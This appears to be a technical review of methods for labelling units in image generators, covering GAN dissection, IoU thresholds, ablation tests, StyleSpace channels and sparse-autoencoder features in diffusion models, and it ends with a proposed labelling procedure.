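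A fixed threshold makes chance matches less likely. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues counted a unit as on only at its top 1% of activations, and required an IoU above 0.04. The IoU expected by chance can't exceed the share of pixels where the unit is on, so here it is at most 0.01. The threshold also limits the scores of good matches. If a class covers 10% of pixels and the unit is on at 1%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the class. Scores from the two versions of dissection are therefore not comparable.

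### Checking the labels against people's descriptions

Bau and colleagues also had people name the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Five to nine online workers saw the pictures that activated a unit most, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words.

For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of those labels matched the word in the descriptions. Most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate.

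Some of the disagreements arose because dissection used more pictures than the workers saw. For one unit, the workers saw mostly sofas in the top 20 pictures, whereas dissection found mostly ceilings across all 1,000. Another unit responded to the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, but the segmentation network has no class for these bars.

This is decent evidence that a unit with a clear meaning usually gets a sensible label. It's weaker evidence that a labelled unit has a clear meaning, because the comparison starts from units that people could name. Bau and colleagues don't report how many of the other 311 units also got a confident label, and chance matches would be most likely among those units.

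*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) demonstrates a further weakness of the second round with a toy example. A unit responds to dogs and cats but not to other animals. Raters who see only its most activating pictures will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because both words fit every picture. Over a set of three pets and three other animals, however, the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

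Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by randomly removing correct concept labels or adding wrong ones. A reliable score should drop in both cases. IoU was one of five that passed. That supports using IoU to choose between labels, but it doesn't show how high an IoU needs to be for a label to be accepted.

### Switching units off and on

To test whether units help to produce the objects they overlap, Bau and colleagues split a layer's activations into a chosen set of units U and the rest, then ran the remaining layers of the generator, f, on altered activations:

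x_a = f(0, rest) and x_i = f(k, rest)

Ablation sets the units in U to zero, which gives the picture x_a. Insertion sets them to a high constant k, which gives the picture x_i. For each unit, k is its mean activation at places where the class is present, weighted towards places that the class covers more fully.

The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the class the segmentation network finds:

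ACE = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

The researchers divide this difference by the class's average presence in unaltered pictures, so that rare and common classes are comparable. If trees normally cover 20% of pixels, but 30% after insertion and 8% after ablation, the result is (30 − 8)/20 = 1.1.

Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a weight α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the intervention changes that unit. They initialized each weight to the unit's IoU divided by the highest IoU, then adjusted the weights by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large weights. They kept the 20 units with the largest final weights.

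Switching off 20 units in a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were switched off. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can't leave out an object that defines the scene, as chairs define a conference room. Alternatively, more than 20 units may contribute to such objects. Ablating larger sets of units would help distinguish these explanations. In images of churches, at least, removing more tree units kept removing more trees.

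The researchers identified by eye 20 units that were active on visible defects in the pictures. Ablating them improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of realism for which lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units as a control left it at 43.17. The improvement therefore came from those particular units, and finding them didn't require object labels.

Whether units can insert an object depends heavily on the surroundings. Setting 20 door units to a high value at one position on a building often produced a door whose size and style fitted the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced nothing, because the later layers amplified it much less there. The door units therefore help cause a door but can't produce one alone. An average causal effect hides this, since it mixes places where a door is possible with places where it isn't.

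The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues tested the labels more directly by choosing units for their IoU with trees instead of their causal effect. Removing the top 20 units cut the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures and left the buildings intact, including walls that the trees had hidden. The labels clearly identify units that help produce trees, but those 20 units aren't the only source, since nearly half of the tree area remained.

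### Rotating a trained layer

If random mixtures of channels matched objects as well as single channels do, there would be no particular reason to label single units. *Network Dissection* tested this by randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet, which replaces each channel with a mixture of channels. A full rotation cut the number of matched concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations cut it by less.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number dropped in both.

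The result doesn't hold for every layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on newer classifiers. In a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, the researchers dissected layers whose output doesn't pass through an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Rotating these layers did not reduce the share of units that matched a concept.

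They link this to which linear changes can be made after the activation function instead of before it. Reordering the channels, or multiplying each by a positive number, has the same effect before or after ReLU. A general rotation before ReLU has no equivalent linear change after it, so ReLU ties the layer's representation to its individual channels. The same is true of leaky ReLU, which Progressive GAN uses in its generator and which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

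That makes it plausible that a GAN's units are more meaningful than random mixtures, but *GAN Dissection* does not include a rotation test to confirm it. The test would take little compute because it needs no retraining. It would add the IoU that arbitrary mixtures of the same activations reach to the shuffled masks' estimate of the IoU a unit reaches by chance.

### StyleSpace: matching channels by their effect

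*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studies what single channels control in StyleGAN2. This generator turns a random vector z, from the space Z, into an intermediate vector w, from the space W. It then computes a scaling value for each channel from w, and these values form StyleSpace, or S. In the full-size face generator, S has 9,088 values, of which 6,048 scale activation maps and the rest affect the conversion to colour.

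A scaling value is one number for the whole picture, so it has no map to threshold. The researchers instead measured where changing it changes the picture:

1. Generate a picture and compute how sensitive each part of it is to a small change in the scaling value, on a 32×32 grid.
2. Segment the picture and reduce the segmentation to the same grid.
3. For each class, keep the most sensitive cells, as many as the class covers.
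4. Divide the number of these cells that lie on the class by the square of the class's area, and find the class with the highest result.
5. Repeat for 1,000 pictures. A channel counts as locally active if the same class wins in most of them and at least twice as often as the runner-up.

Dividing by the square of the area favours small regions. If hair covers 200 cells and 120 of the sensitive cells lie on it, its score is 120/200² = 0.003. If a mouth covers 20 cells and 8 of the sensitive cells lie on it, its score is 8/20² = 0.02. The mouth scores higher, even though the sensitive cells cover only 40% of it, compared with 60% of the hair.

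In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) were locally active, compared with 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. Aligned faces probably make it easier for the same region to rank first across pictures. These percentages can't be compared with the share of units that dissection labels, because the two methods measure different things.

For a more general comparison of the three spaces, Wu and colleagues used classifiers for 40 facial attributes, such as smiling or grey hair, and kept the 31 that were common enough in the generated faces. They trained regressors to predict the attributes from the numbers in each space and computed three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

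| | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Disentanglement is high if each number is tied to at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute is tied to at most one number. Informativeness measures how accurately the numbers predict the attributes. W and S are almost equally informative, but S separates the attributes much better, as the toy layer did before its rotation.

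These scores measure association, so the researchers also changed single channels to see the effects. They tested the top 30 candidate channels for each of 26 attributes and found at least one controlling channel for 16 of the attributes. They found none for vaguer attributes, such as "young" or "chubby". Changing gender, grey hair or lipstick through one channel shifted other attributes less than two earlier methods that change many channels at once.

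A channel's overlap with a mask shows where the channel acts, but not which attribute it controls. In the face generator, separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it wears an earring. These channels are disentangled, but all of them would get the label "ear". Conversely, a unit whose map outlines cars with a perfect IoU could still be entangled, changing their colour, shape and background all at once.

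### Low IoUs and units with several concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak. Even the best example units in *Network Dissection* reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that paper gives no reason for its cut-off of 0.04. Many units can also share a concept, with up to 37 units in one ResNet matching "airplane". Removing single units usually does little damage to a classifier.

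IoU heavily penalizes coarse maps, which partly answers the first objection. In a Progressive GAN that makes 256×256 pictures, a layer-4 map has only 8×8 values, each covering 32×32 pixels. The masks are also imperfect, since the segmentation network in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. A strict threshold limits the score too, as the 1% example shows. In the same study, a classifier unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes still distinguished ImageNet's airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

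*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that changing the cut-off alters the number of matched units but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but doesn't show that any particular label is right.

For each of 365 scene types, the 2020 study removed the 20 most important of the 512 units in a classifier layer. Accuracy at telling that scene from the others fell to 53.0% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Small groups of units can therefore matter a great deal, but the researchers chose these groups for their effect on accuracy, not for their labels. The tree units are better evidence for the labels. Freiesleben considers *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction because it manipulates units.

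If many units respond to tables, this weakens the claim that a single unit represents them. It is less of a problem for the claim that each of those units responds to little else. Dissection is poorly suited to testing the second claim because it keeps only each unit's best label.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled a classifier's units with combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields other than football fields. Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

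They then inspected 128 units by hand. About 69% had a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. A single label would have hidden the broader meaning of the first group and the mixture in the second. The exact formulas may not be the best ones, because the search keeps only the ten best candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search can miss the best formula, and offers an exact search instead.

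Longer formulas also mean more candidates, and with more candidates it is easier to find a good match by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive an error bound that makes this precise. With probability 1 − δ, every measured IoU lies within

√(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where |C| is the number of candidate concepts and n is the number of independent samples in the union of the two masks. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043 for one concept and 0.069 for 390, the number of classes in *GAN Dissection* before the split into halves. Actual errors are usually smaller than such a bound. But n is much smaller than the number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels are so alike.

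Yan and colleagues also give a practical test of a label's stability, which is to draw a new set of pictures from the original set, with repeats allowed, label the unit again, and do this 100 times. If the label is "table" 97 times, it doesn't depend much on which pictures were in the sample. If "table", "desk" and "chair" each come up about a third of the time, reporting all three is more honest than reporting only the most common one. A stable label can still reflect position or the segmentation network's mistakes, so this test doesn't replace the shuffled masks.

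## Labelling units in a diffusion model

The channels of a diffusion U-Net have activation maps, as those of a GAN generator do, so in principle GAN dissection can be applied to them. A brief search of arXiv found no published study that does this with a diffusion model's raw channels, though it could have missed one. *Cones* (2023) identifies "concept neurons" in a text-to-image model, but these are parameters of the attention layers, and a parameter has no activation map to compare with a mask.

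Researchers have instead labelled features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from the channels. Labelling either kind of unit in a diffusion model involves several choices that don't arise with a GAN.

### What to decide first

The choice of pictures for labelling units depends on the noise level. Photographs with hand-drawn masks work well at low timesteps. At the highest timesteps, the network is in effect starting a new picture, which the photograph's masks don't describe. Studying these early steps of generation therefore requires generated pictures, with masks that another network draws once the pictures are finished.

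Activations can carry information about object names from the prompt. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained classifiers to recognise cat and dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.5's bottleneck activations. With an empty prompt at timestep 25, accuracy was 70.0%. It rose to 85.3% when the prompt included the breed that CLIP predicted from the photograph. A unit that matches "Samoyed" under such a prompt may do so because of the text, so an empty prompt is safer for photographs. Generating pictures usually requires a prompt, and most text-to-image models then run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. Classifier-free guidance, as this technique is called, exaggerates the difference between the two runs. The activations used to label units should all come from the same kind of run.

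A raw channel is the same unit at every timestep, so labelling it at several timesteps shows whether its label changes. Averaging its maps over timesteps before labelling would hide any change.

The smallest object a unit can match depends on the resolution of its block. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the bottleneck has an 8×8 grid for a 512×512 image, so each cell covers 64×64 pixels. If a unit is active across one whole cell, its IoU with an object that fills less than half of that cell can't reach 0.5, however reliably the unit responds to the object.

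Each transformer block also has two kinds of raw unit, the channels of its output and the hidden units of its MLP layers. The MLP layers are small fully connected networks inside the block, and interpretability papers usually call their hidden units neurons. Only the neurons come straight after a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, so they are more likely than the output channels to be individually meaningful.

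The masks limit which labels a unit can receive. Bau and colleagues warn in *Network Dissection* that a unit for a concept missing from the labelled data won't score well, even if people would recognise the concept at once. An open-vocabulary segmenter, which isn't tied to a fixed list of classes, reduces this problem but produces many near-synonymous labels.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

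Dissection relies on training to produce units that each stand for something people recognise, as Bau and colleagues (2020) acknowledge. Training might not do so, for example because of superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has channels. Each concept gets its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. A layer with 1,280 channels has room for only 1,280 perpendicular directions, but many more fit if they can overlap. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a bound of at least exp(dε²/8) directions for a layer with d channels, if their dot products are all at most ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.25, that is exp(10), or about 22,000.

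Suppose a layer with two channels represents three classes. Chair pixels have the activations (1, 0), table pixels (0, 1) and lamp pixels (0.6, 0.8). The first channel responds to chairs and lamps, the second to tables and lamps, and no threshold on either channel picks out lamps alone. If a chair and a table were both present at one position, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, their combined activations would be the same as a lamp's. Because of this interference, superposition works best when few concepts occur together.

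An SAE tries to recover the directions. The usual version for diffusion models computes:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation vector at one position, and z has one value for each SAE feature. W_enc scores every feature, and TopK keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as x̂, a weighted sum of at most k columns of W_dec plus the offset b. Training uses no labels and adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make x̂ close to x.

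For the toy layer, the SAE needs three features, with k = 1 and b = 0. A lamp pixel scores 0.6 for chair, 0.8 for table and 1 for lamp. TopK keeps only the lamp score, and the decoder returns (0.6, 0.8) exactly. One feature's values, laid out on the image grid, form an activation map, so dissection works on features as it does on channels.

Clean SAE features are not evidence that individual channels are clean, though. If a rotation R mixes the channels, replacing W_enc with W_enc Rᵀ, W_dec with R W_dec and b with Rb leaves z unchanged. An SAE can therefore have the same features, with the same maps and labels, whether each channel in the layer represents one concept or the channels are thoroughly mixed.

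### Naming SAE features by their masks

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, come close to GAN dissection because they name features by their overlap with masks. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted time from t = 1, pure noise, to t = 0, the finished picture:

1. Generate pictures from 200,000 captions in 50 denoising steps. At the first, middle and last steps, save what each of three transformer blocks adds to its input. One block is in the encoder, one at the bottleneck and one in the decoder.
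2. Train a separate SAE for each block and timestep, and for the runs with and without the prompt. Each SAE expands 1,280 channels into 5,120 features, with k set to 10 or 20.
3. Generate pictures from 40,000 other captions. RAM, an image tagger, lists the objects in each picture, Grounding DINO locates them, and SAM outlines them.
4. Rescale each feature's map to run from 0 to 1, and count the feature as on wherever the value is above 0.1.
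5. Add an object's name to the feature's list if the IoU between the map and the object's mask is above 0.5.

A feature can have several names. One feature's list includes "lawn", "golf course", "grass", "football field" and "field", which together reasonably describe a patch of short grass.

The cut-off of 0.5 isn't comparable to the 0.05 in *GAN Dissection*. *GAN Dissection* pools all pictures into one IoU, so every false alarm lowers a unit's score. Tinaz and colleagues appear to apply their cut-off to each picture separately. A feature could then be labelled "dog" after a few good matches, even if it also responds to unrelated things in thousands of other pictures.

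The features most active in example pictures fall into three kinds. Most respond to a region with one meaning, such as the pavement, a face or a hat. Others are active almost everywhere and seem to represent style or setting. The third kind fires in the same place, such as a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows.

Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the position-only features are artefacts. TopK allows k features at every position, and if the SAE can't find that many meaningful ones, it may use the spare slots to reduce its error in other ways. The features may also reflect position information that the network really carries. Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes to read a position's row and column from the input to four blocks of a related model, and the probes were 95% to 99% accurate. In either case, these features are easy to mislabel. A feature that is always on in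 the top half of the picture has an IoU of 0.8 with any sky that fills the top 40%, so it could easily be labelled "sky".

### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues also use the lists of names to predict where things will appear. For each position, they take the most active features, look up their names, and convert the names to Word2Vec embeddings, vectors that place words with related meanings close together. A position is included in the mask for "church" if its embedding is similar enough to that of "church".

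On pictures from 5,000 new captions, masks predicted from the bottleneck at the first step had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the masks of the finished pictures, even though the model's own estimate of the final picture still shows nothing recognisable at that step. The predictions improved until about halfway through denoising and then levelled off, partly because the reference masks were often worse than the predicted ones. The best masks came from the decoder block, and the worst came from the bottleneck, which has a coarse grid.

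The researchers used the DDIM sampler, which in its usual form adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. It therefore isn't surprising that the information exists so early. The more interesting finding is that a simple lookup on one block's features recovers some of the layout.

How much it recovers is hard to judge because the paper gives no baseline for this test. A mask that covers the whole picture has an IoU equal to the object's share of the picture, so it would score 0.25 for objects that fill a quarter of the picture, even though it contains no information about where they are. Scoring each predicted mask against a different picture with the same noun would show how much of the 0.26 depends on the particular picture.

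### Moving objects to a chosen quadrant

The editing experiment is better evidence that the features matter. Tinaz and colleagues took ten common objects, including a dog, a banana and a phone, and tried to confine each to one quadrant of the picture. They selected every bottleneck feature with the object's name in its list, then changed the block's contribution Δ at each position:

- inside the quadrant: Δ + β‖z‖ · Σ f_c
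- outside it: Δ − Σ f_c

Here f_c is the column of W_dec for feature c, and the sum runs over the selected features. The strength β is multiplied by the length of z at that position. Adding vectors to Δ, instead of decoding an edited z, preserves whatever the SAE does not reconstruct. But the second line subtracts each vector once regardless of how active the feature was, so the removal is exact only where the feature's activation is 1.

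CLIPSeg, a network that segments objects from a text description, then located the object in the finished image. An edit succeeded if the object's centre of mass was in the intended quadrant. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, the researchers added a single style feature, such as "cartoon" or "painting", at every position and checked whether the image's CLIP similarity to the target style increased.

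| Part of denoising edited | Object in the chosen quadrant | Picture closer to the target style |
|---|---|---|
| Early, t from 1.0 to 0.6 | 80% | 69% |
| Middle, t from 0.6 to 0.2 | 35% | 93% |
| Final, t from 0.2 to 0 | 23% | 78% |

Chance is 25% for the quadrants. Early edits therefore control where objects go, and the researchers treat the middle and final results as no better than chance. Their explanation is that the layout has settled by the middle of denoising, while style can still change. The style percentages call for more caution because even a tiny increase in similarity counts as a success. Final edits counted as successes 78% of the time but changed little more than fine texture.

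The quadrant edits also differed in strength between stages, with β set to 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so weaker edits could explain part of the drop. A stronger edit might not have helped in the middle, where the edits already distorted the pictures. In one case, a teacup in the target quadrant turned into a book while the large book elsewhere in the picture stayed where it was, which still suggests that the layout was fixed.

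Early edits needed a high strength, and the researchers suspect this was because information leaked around them. The U-Net's skip connections carry information past the bottleneck, and the run without the prompt provides another path. A failed edit at the bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores a feature.

The labels also leave much of the activations unexplained. The SAEs account for 36% to 78% of the variance, depending on the block, timestep and k, and for 37% to 65% in the runs with the prompt, which the researchers focus on. The rest may include concepts that no feature captures. Several features also often fire on the same region, such as the food in a bowl, so counting labelled features would overstate the number of objects the SAE has found. Each of these features may represent a different aspect of the region, such as "food" or "round".

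The study also did not label the 1,280 original channels or use them for the edits. Its results show that useful directions exist in these blocks, but not that the SAE was needed to find them.

### Naming features without masks

Other studies name or score SAE features using the pictures that activate them most. Two compare the features with MLP neurons, but none clearly tests the block's output channels.

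Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate a picture in one step. They trained SAEs with 5,120 features on four transformer blocks. For the encoder block, they asked GPT-4o to describe each feature briefly, based on pictures that activate it to different degrees, with the inactive regions faded out. The descriptions include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Indoor plants and greenery". Descriptions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory because those features have subtler effects.

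To test the descriptions, the researchers generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to each one. On average, the described feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random pictures. This test can show when a feature fails to respond to some examples of the object it supposedly detects, which masks alone can miss. For example, a feature might outline sunglasses perfectly in its most activating pictures but respond to only half of all sunglasses.

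They also measured how alike a feature's top pictures are, using the average CLIP similarity between pairs:

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Bottleneck | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Decoder, first block | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Decoder, second block | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pictures score 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt score 0.89. In the encoder block, principal components, which are one rotation of the channels, score only 0.58 on average and 0.66 for the top 50. SAE features score higher everywhere, though only slightly at the bottleneck.

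Part of this lead could come from how the pictures were chosen. For SAE features, the researchers sampled from the top 5% of pictures that activate the feature. If a feature is active in 1,000 of 50,000 pictures, its sample comes from the top 50, while a neuron active in every picture would be sampled from the top 2,500, which are bound to be more varied. Sampling from the same number of top pictures for both would be fairer. It is also unclear which units "neurons" refers to in the table. In the paper's editing test, they are the 51,200 hidden units of a block's MLP layers. If the table uses the same definition, it doesn't cover the 1,280 output channels.

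That editing test transfers features from one picture to another while the model generates them, for example from a pig to a bunny. A segmentation network outlines both animals, and the most distinctive features inside the pig's outline replace those inside the bunny's. SAE features did better than neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit, all except object deletion. Transferring the block's entire contribution inside the outline also worked very well, but the SAE can transfer just part of the pig, such as its ears.

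*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on Flux. One call to a vision-language model describes what the pictures that activate a unit most have in common, and another judges whether a given picture fits the description. SAE features generally scored higher than MLP neurons, but several neurons had exceptionally high scores and responded to connected areas of the picture with a fixed meaning. These neurons are the most direct sign in these studies that a diffusion model has some clean single units, which an average over all neurons would hide. However, this evidence rests on inspection, and the researchers warn that their scores may reward simple properties such as colour.

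A small number of Flux's channels hold most of the variance, which is a reason for caution in labelling its raw channels. When a sparse autoencoder was trained on the unscaled activations, more than 99% of its features were dead, meaning that they almost never activated. Rescaling the activations cut this to below 30%.

Kim and colleagues used photographs and an empty prompt, but averaged the activations over all positions before training their SAEs. Their features therefore have no maps, and can indicate what kind of picture the input is but not where anything is in it. They scored a feature's purity by taking the ten photographs that activate it most and computing the standard deviation of their class numbers. On the pet photographs, the best layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 8.6 and the bottleneck averaged 9.5.

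The standard deviation of class numbers is a poor measure of purity, because the numbers are arbitrary. A mix of breeds 3 and 4 counts as nearly pure, while a mix of breeds 3 and 30 doesn't. The dataset has 37 breeds, and ten random photographs would have a standard deviation of roughly 10, so even the best layer isn't far below chance. The results are more convincing on the more varied photographs of Caltech-101, which has about 100 classes. There the bottleneck averaged 9.4, and the decoder layer that did best on pets averaged 21.3. Users may therefore need different layers for different kinds of label.

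*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses one SAE across all timesteps of a diffusion transformer. A small network rescales and shifts the activations according to the timestep, so that the same features can be used throughout denoising. The study mainly measures how well the SAE preserves the model's behaviour. Replacing activations in PixArt with their reconstructions raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 7.30 to 7.45, or to 7.93 when the SAE lacked the timestep adjustment. At one late block, however, the SAE without the adjustment did less damage.

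Good reconstruction doesn't establish what any feature means, and *TIDE* offers only examples as evidence of meaning. It averages activations over 1,000 pictures that share an element, such as a beak, and highlights the positions most similar to the average. This suggests that there is a direction for beaks, but *TIDE* doesn't score any single feature against masks or compare its features with raw units.

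*CASL* (2026) instead starts with concepts that people have defined. It trains an SAE on U-Net activations, fits a linear map linking selected features to those concepts, and checks the resulting directions by steering the model. This is useful for editing a known attribute, but less so for finding out what single features represent, because the map can combine several of them.

### A working order

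The following procedure labels raw channels and SAE features on equal terms, so that each can serve as a baseline for the other:

1. Fix the block, timestep, prompt setting and list of classes before looking at any labels. Trying many settings and reporting the best one makes chance matches more likely.
2. Split the pictures into three sets, one to train the SAE, one to choose thresholds and labels, and one for the final scores.
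3. Save the raw activations. For 10,000 pictures, a 16×16 grid with 1,280 channels takes about 6.6 GB at two bytes per value.
4. Label the raw channels, adding up overlap and union over all pictures. Channels can be negative, so test values below a threshold as well as above one. Choose the threshold separately for each channel and class. The fixed cut-off of 0.1 works for SAE features because TopK makes most of their values zero, but a rescaled raw channel could exceed it almost everywhere.
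5. Apply random rotations to the channels and label the mixtures in the same way.
6. Train the SAE, and report its explained variance and its share of dead features next to any count of labels.
7. Label the SAE features with the same masks and rules. Since 5,120 features have four times as many chances of a lucky match as 1,280 channels, compare the channels with random subsets of 1,280 features.
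8. Shuffle the masks between pictures, as for a GAN. Also look for units whose maps hardly vary from picture to picture, which is how Tinaz and colleagues found their position-only features.
9. Group units that fire on the same regions, so that five features on one bowl of food don't count as five objects.
10. Train a linear probe for every class that has no labelled unit. Freiesleben points out that only about a quarter of the concepts in *Network Dissection*'s dataset matched any unit, so there may be many such classes.
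11. Edit the units with the best labels, at timesteps when the layout can still change, and make equally large edits to unrelated units as a control. Measure the result with a segmentation network that didn't supply the labels. If the model uses classifier-free guidance, don't add the same vector to both runs. Surkov and colleagues found that the two effects work against each other, and got the best results by adding the vector with the prompt and subtracting it without.

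Someone with little time could leave out the SAE and still test whether a diffusion model's own channels match objects better than arbitrary mixtures of those channels do.

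## Comparing units in diffusion models and GANs

Dissecting a GAN and a diffusion model in the same way, with both trained and tested on the same kind of picture, would show which has the cleaner units. The share of single units that each match or control one concept, and little else, is a fairer measure than the count, because a network with more channels can have more such units but a smaller share of them. For example, if 100 of a GAN's 512 channels match an object and 150 of a U-Net's 1,280 do, the U-Net has more matches but the GAN has the larger share, about 20% against 12%.

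Nobody seems to have published a comparison of units in diffusion models and GANs. Four searches of arXiv and two of the wider web in late 2026 found no study that dissects both. Researchers do study how diffusion models work inside. In *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025) screened 1,489 papers and kept 81, of which 35 analyse latent spaces. Three answers are therefore still open: diffusion units are more mixed than GAN units, they are at least as clean, or the evidence doesn't yet allow a ranking.

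### The case that diffusion units are more mixed

Bau and colleagues labelled individual GAN channels and removed trees from generated images by switching off 20 channels. Wu and colleagues changed lipstick or grey hair by adjusting a single StyleGAN2 channel for each. People who want similar control over a diffusion model have usually trained an additional component, such as a sparse autoencoder or a set of directions.

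Many of these directions are in h-space, the activations at the bottleneck of the U-Net. Kwon, Jeong and Uh showed in 2022 that shifting these activations edits the picture in meaningful ways. Their method, Asyrp, changes a denoising step to:

x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t)

P_t is the network's current estimate of the finished picture, and D_t points back towards the noise. The shift Δh_t changes only P_t, because changing D_t in the same way could cancel the edit. A separate predictor learns the shift for each attribute, such as a smile.

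Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, start from the view that h-space has no ready-made controls of its own. They borrow them from StyleSpace, the per-channel scaling values of StyleGAN2:

1. Pick StyleSpace channels with clear and distinct effects. An existing method groups channels by how they change pictures, and a vision-language model discards groups without a clear meaning.
2. Find StyleSpace values that roughly reproduce a photograph. Generate this reconstruction, and a copy with one channel changed.
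3. Add the same noise to the photograph, the reconstruction and the copy. Run a frozen U-Net on each and save its bottleneck activations.
4. Measure the shift from the reconstruction's activations to the copy's, and carry it over to the photograph's activations.
5. Train one network to predict this shift from the channel change, the timestep and the photograph's activations.

The fourth step compares two StyleGAN pictures because comparing the copy directly with the photograph would mix changes from the edit with StyleGAN's reconstruction errors.

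Sun and colleagues also avoid simply adding the shift, because that changes the length of the activation vector:

‖h + Δh‖² = ‖h‖² + 2⟨h, Δh⟩ + ‖Δh‖²

Even a shift at right angles to h makes h longer. If h has length 1 and the shift has length 0.5, their sum has length 1.12. The bottleneck's length is normally correlated with that of the skip connections, and a mismatch causes visible defects. GeoNaviDiff instead moves the vector along the surface of a sphere, which keeps its length fixed.

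The resulting controls scored 0.76 for disentanglement on human faces, 0.73 on animal faces and 0.69 on cars. The best scores among the other methods were 0.61, 0.57 and 0.62. Their edits also changed the rest of the picture less than Asyrp's did.

These scores describe controls that come from StyleGAN, so they don't measure how mixed the U-Net's channels are. The learned shift depends on the photograph and the timestep, and it can change every channel at once. The main comparison doesn't include edits to single h-space channels, which might have worked for some attributes.

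Needing a tool to edit images is only indirect evidence that a diffusion model's channels are mixed. InterfaceGAN edited StyleGAN's images along directions that used all 512 numbers of the latent vector, which could have suggested that StyleGAN had no single-channel controls, but Wu and colleagues later found some by examining the channels. A similar check for Asyrp would apply a learned shift, such as the one that adds a smile, only to the few channels it changes most and see whether the smile still appears.

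*DisDiff* (2023) gets disentangled factors from a diffusion model by adding training losses. This shows that the losses help, but not how many clean channels an ordinary diffusion model has.

### Looking at raw channels

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. They optimised the compressed input of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to activate one raw channel in a decoder layer as strongly as possible. They did the same for features of a sparse autoencoder on that layer.

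The optimised pictures for channel 25 mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Channel 1214 gave butterfly shapes at timestep 1 but only noise at timesteps 181 and 401. Most raw channels gave nothing recognisable. Many autoencoder features were clearer, and one produced a human figure at two of its three most active timesteps.

This supports the view that the layer's channels are mixed, but the researchers judged the pictures by eye and used only the first 30 channels and 30 features to tune the method. The optimised pictures also raised channel 25's activation to 14.3, far above its usual 3 to 5, so they may show little about how it normally behaves. The real pictures that activated this channel most were all of animals, so a dissection with the class "animal" might give it a respectable score, even though it would fail as a detector of dogs.

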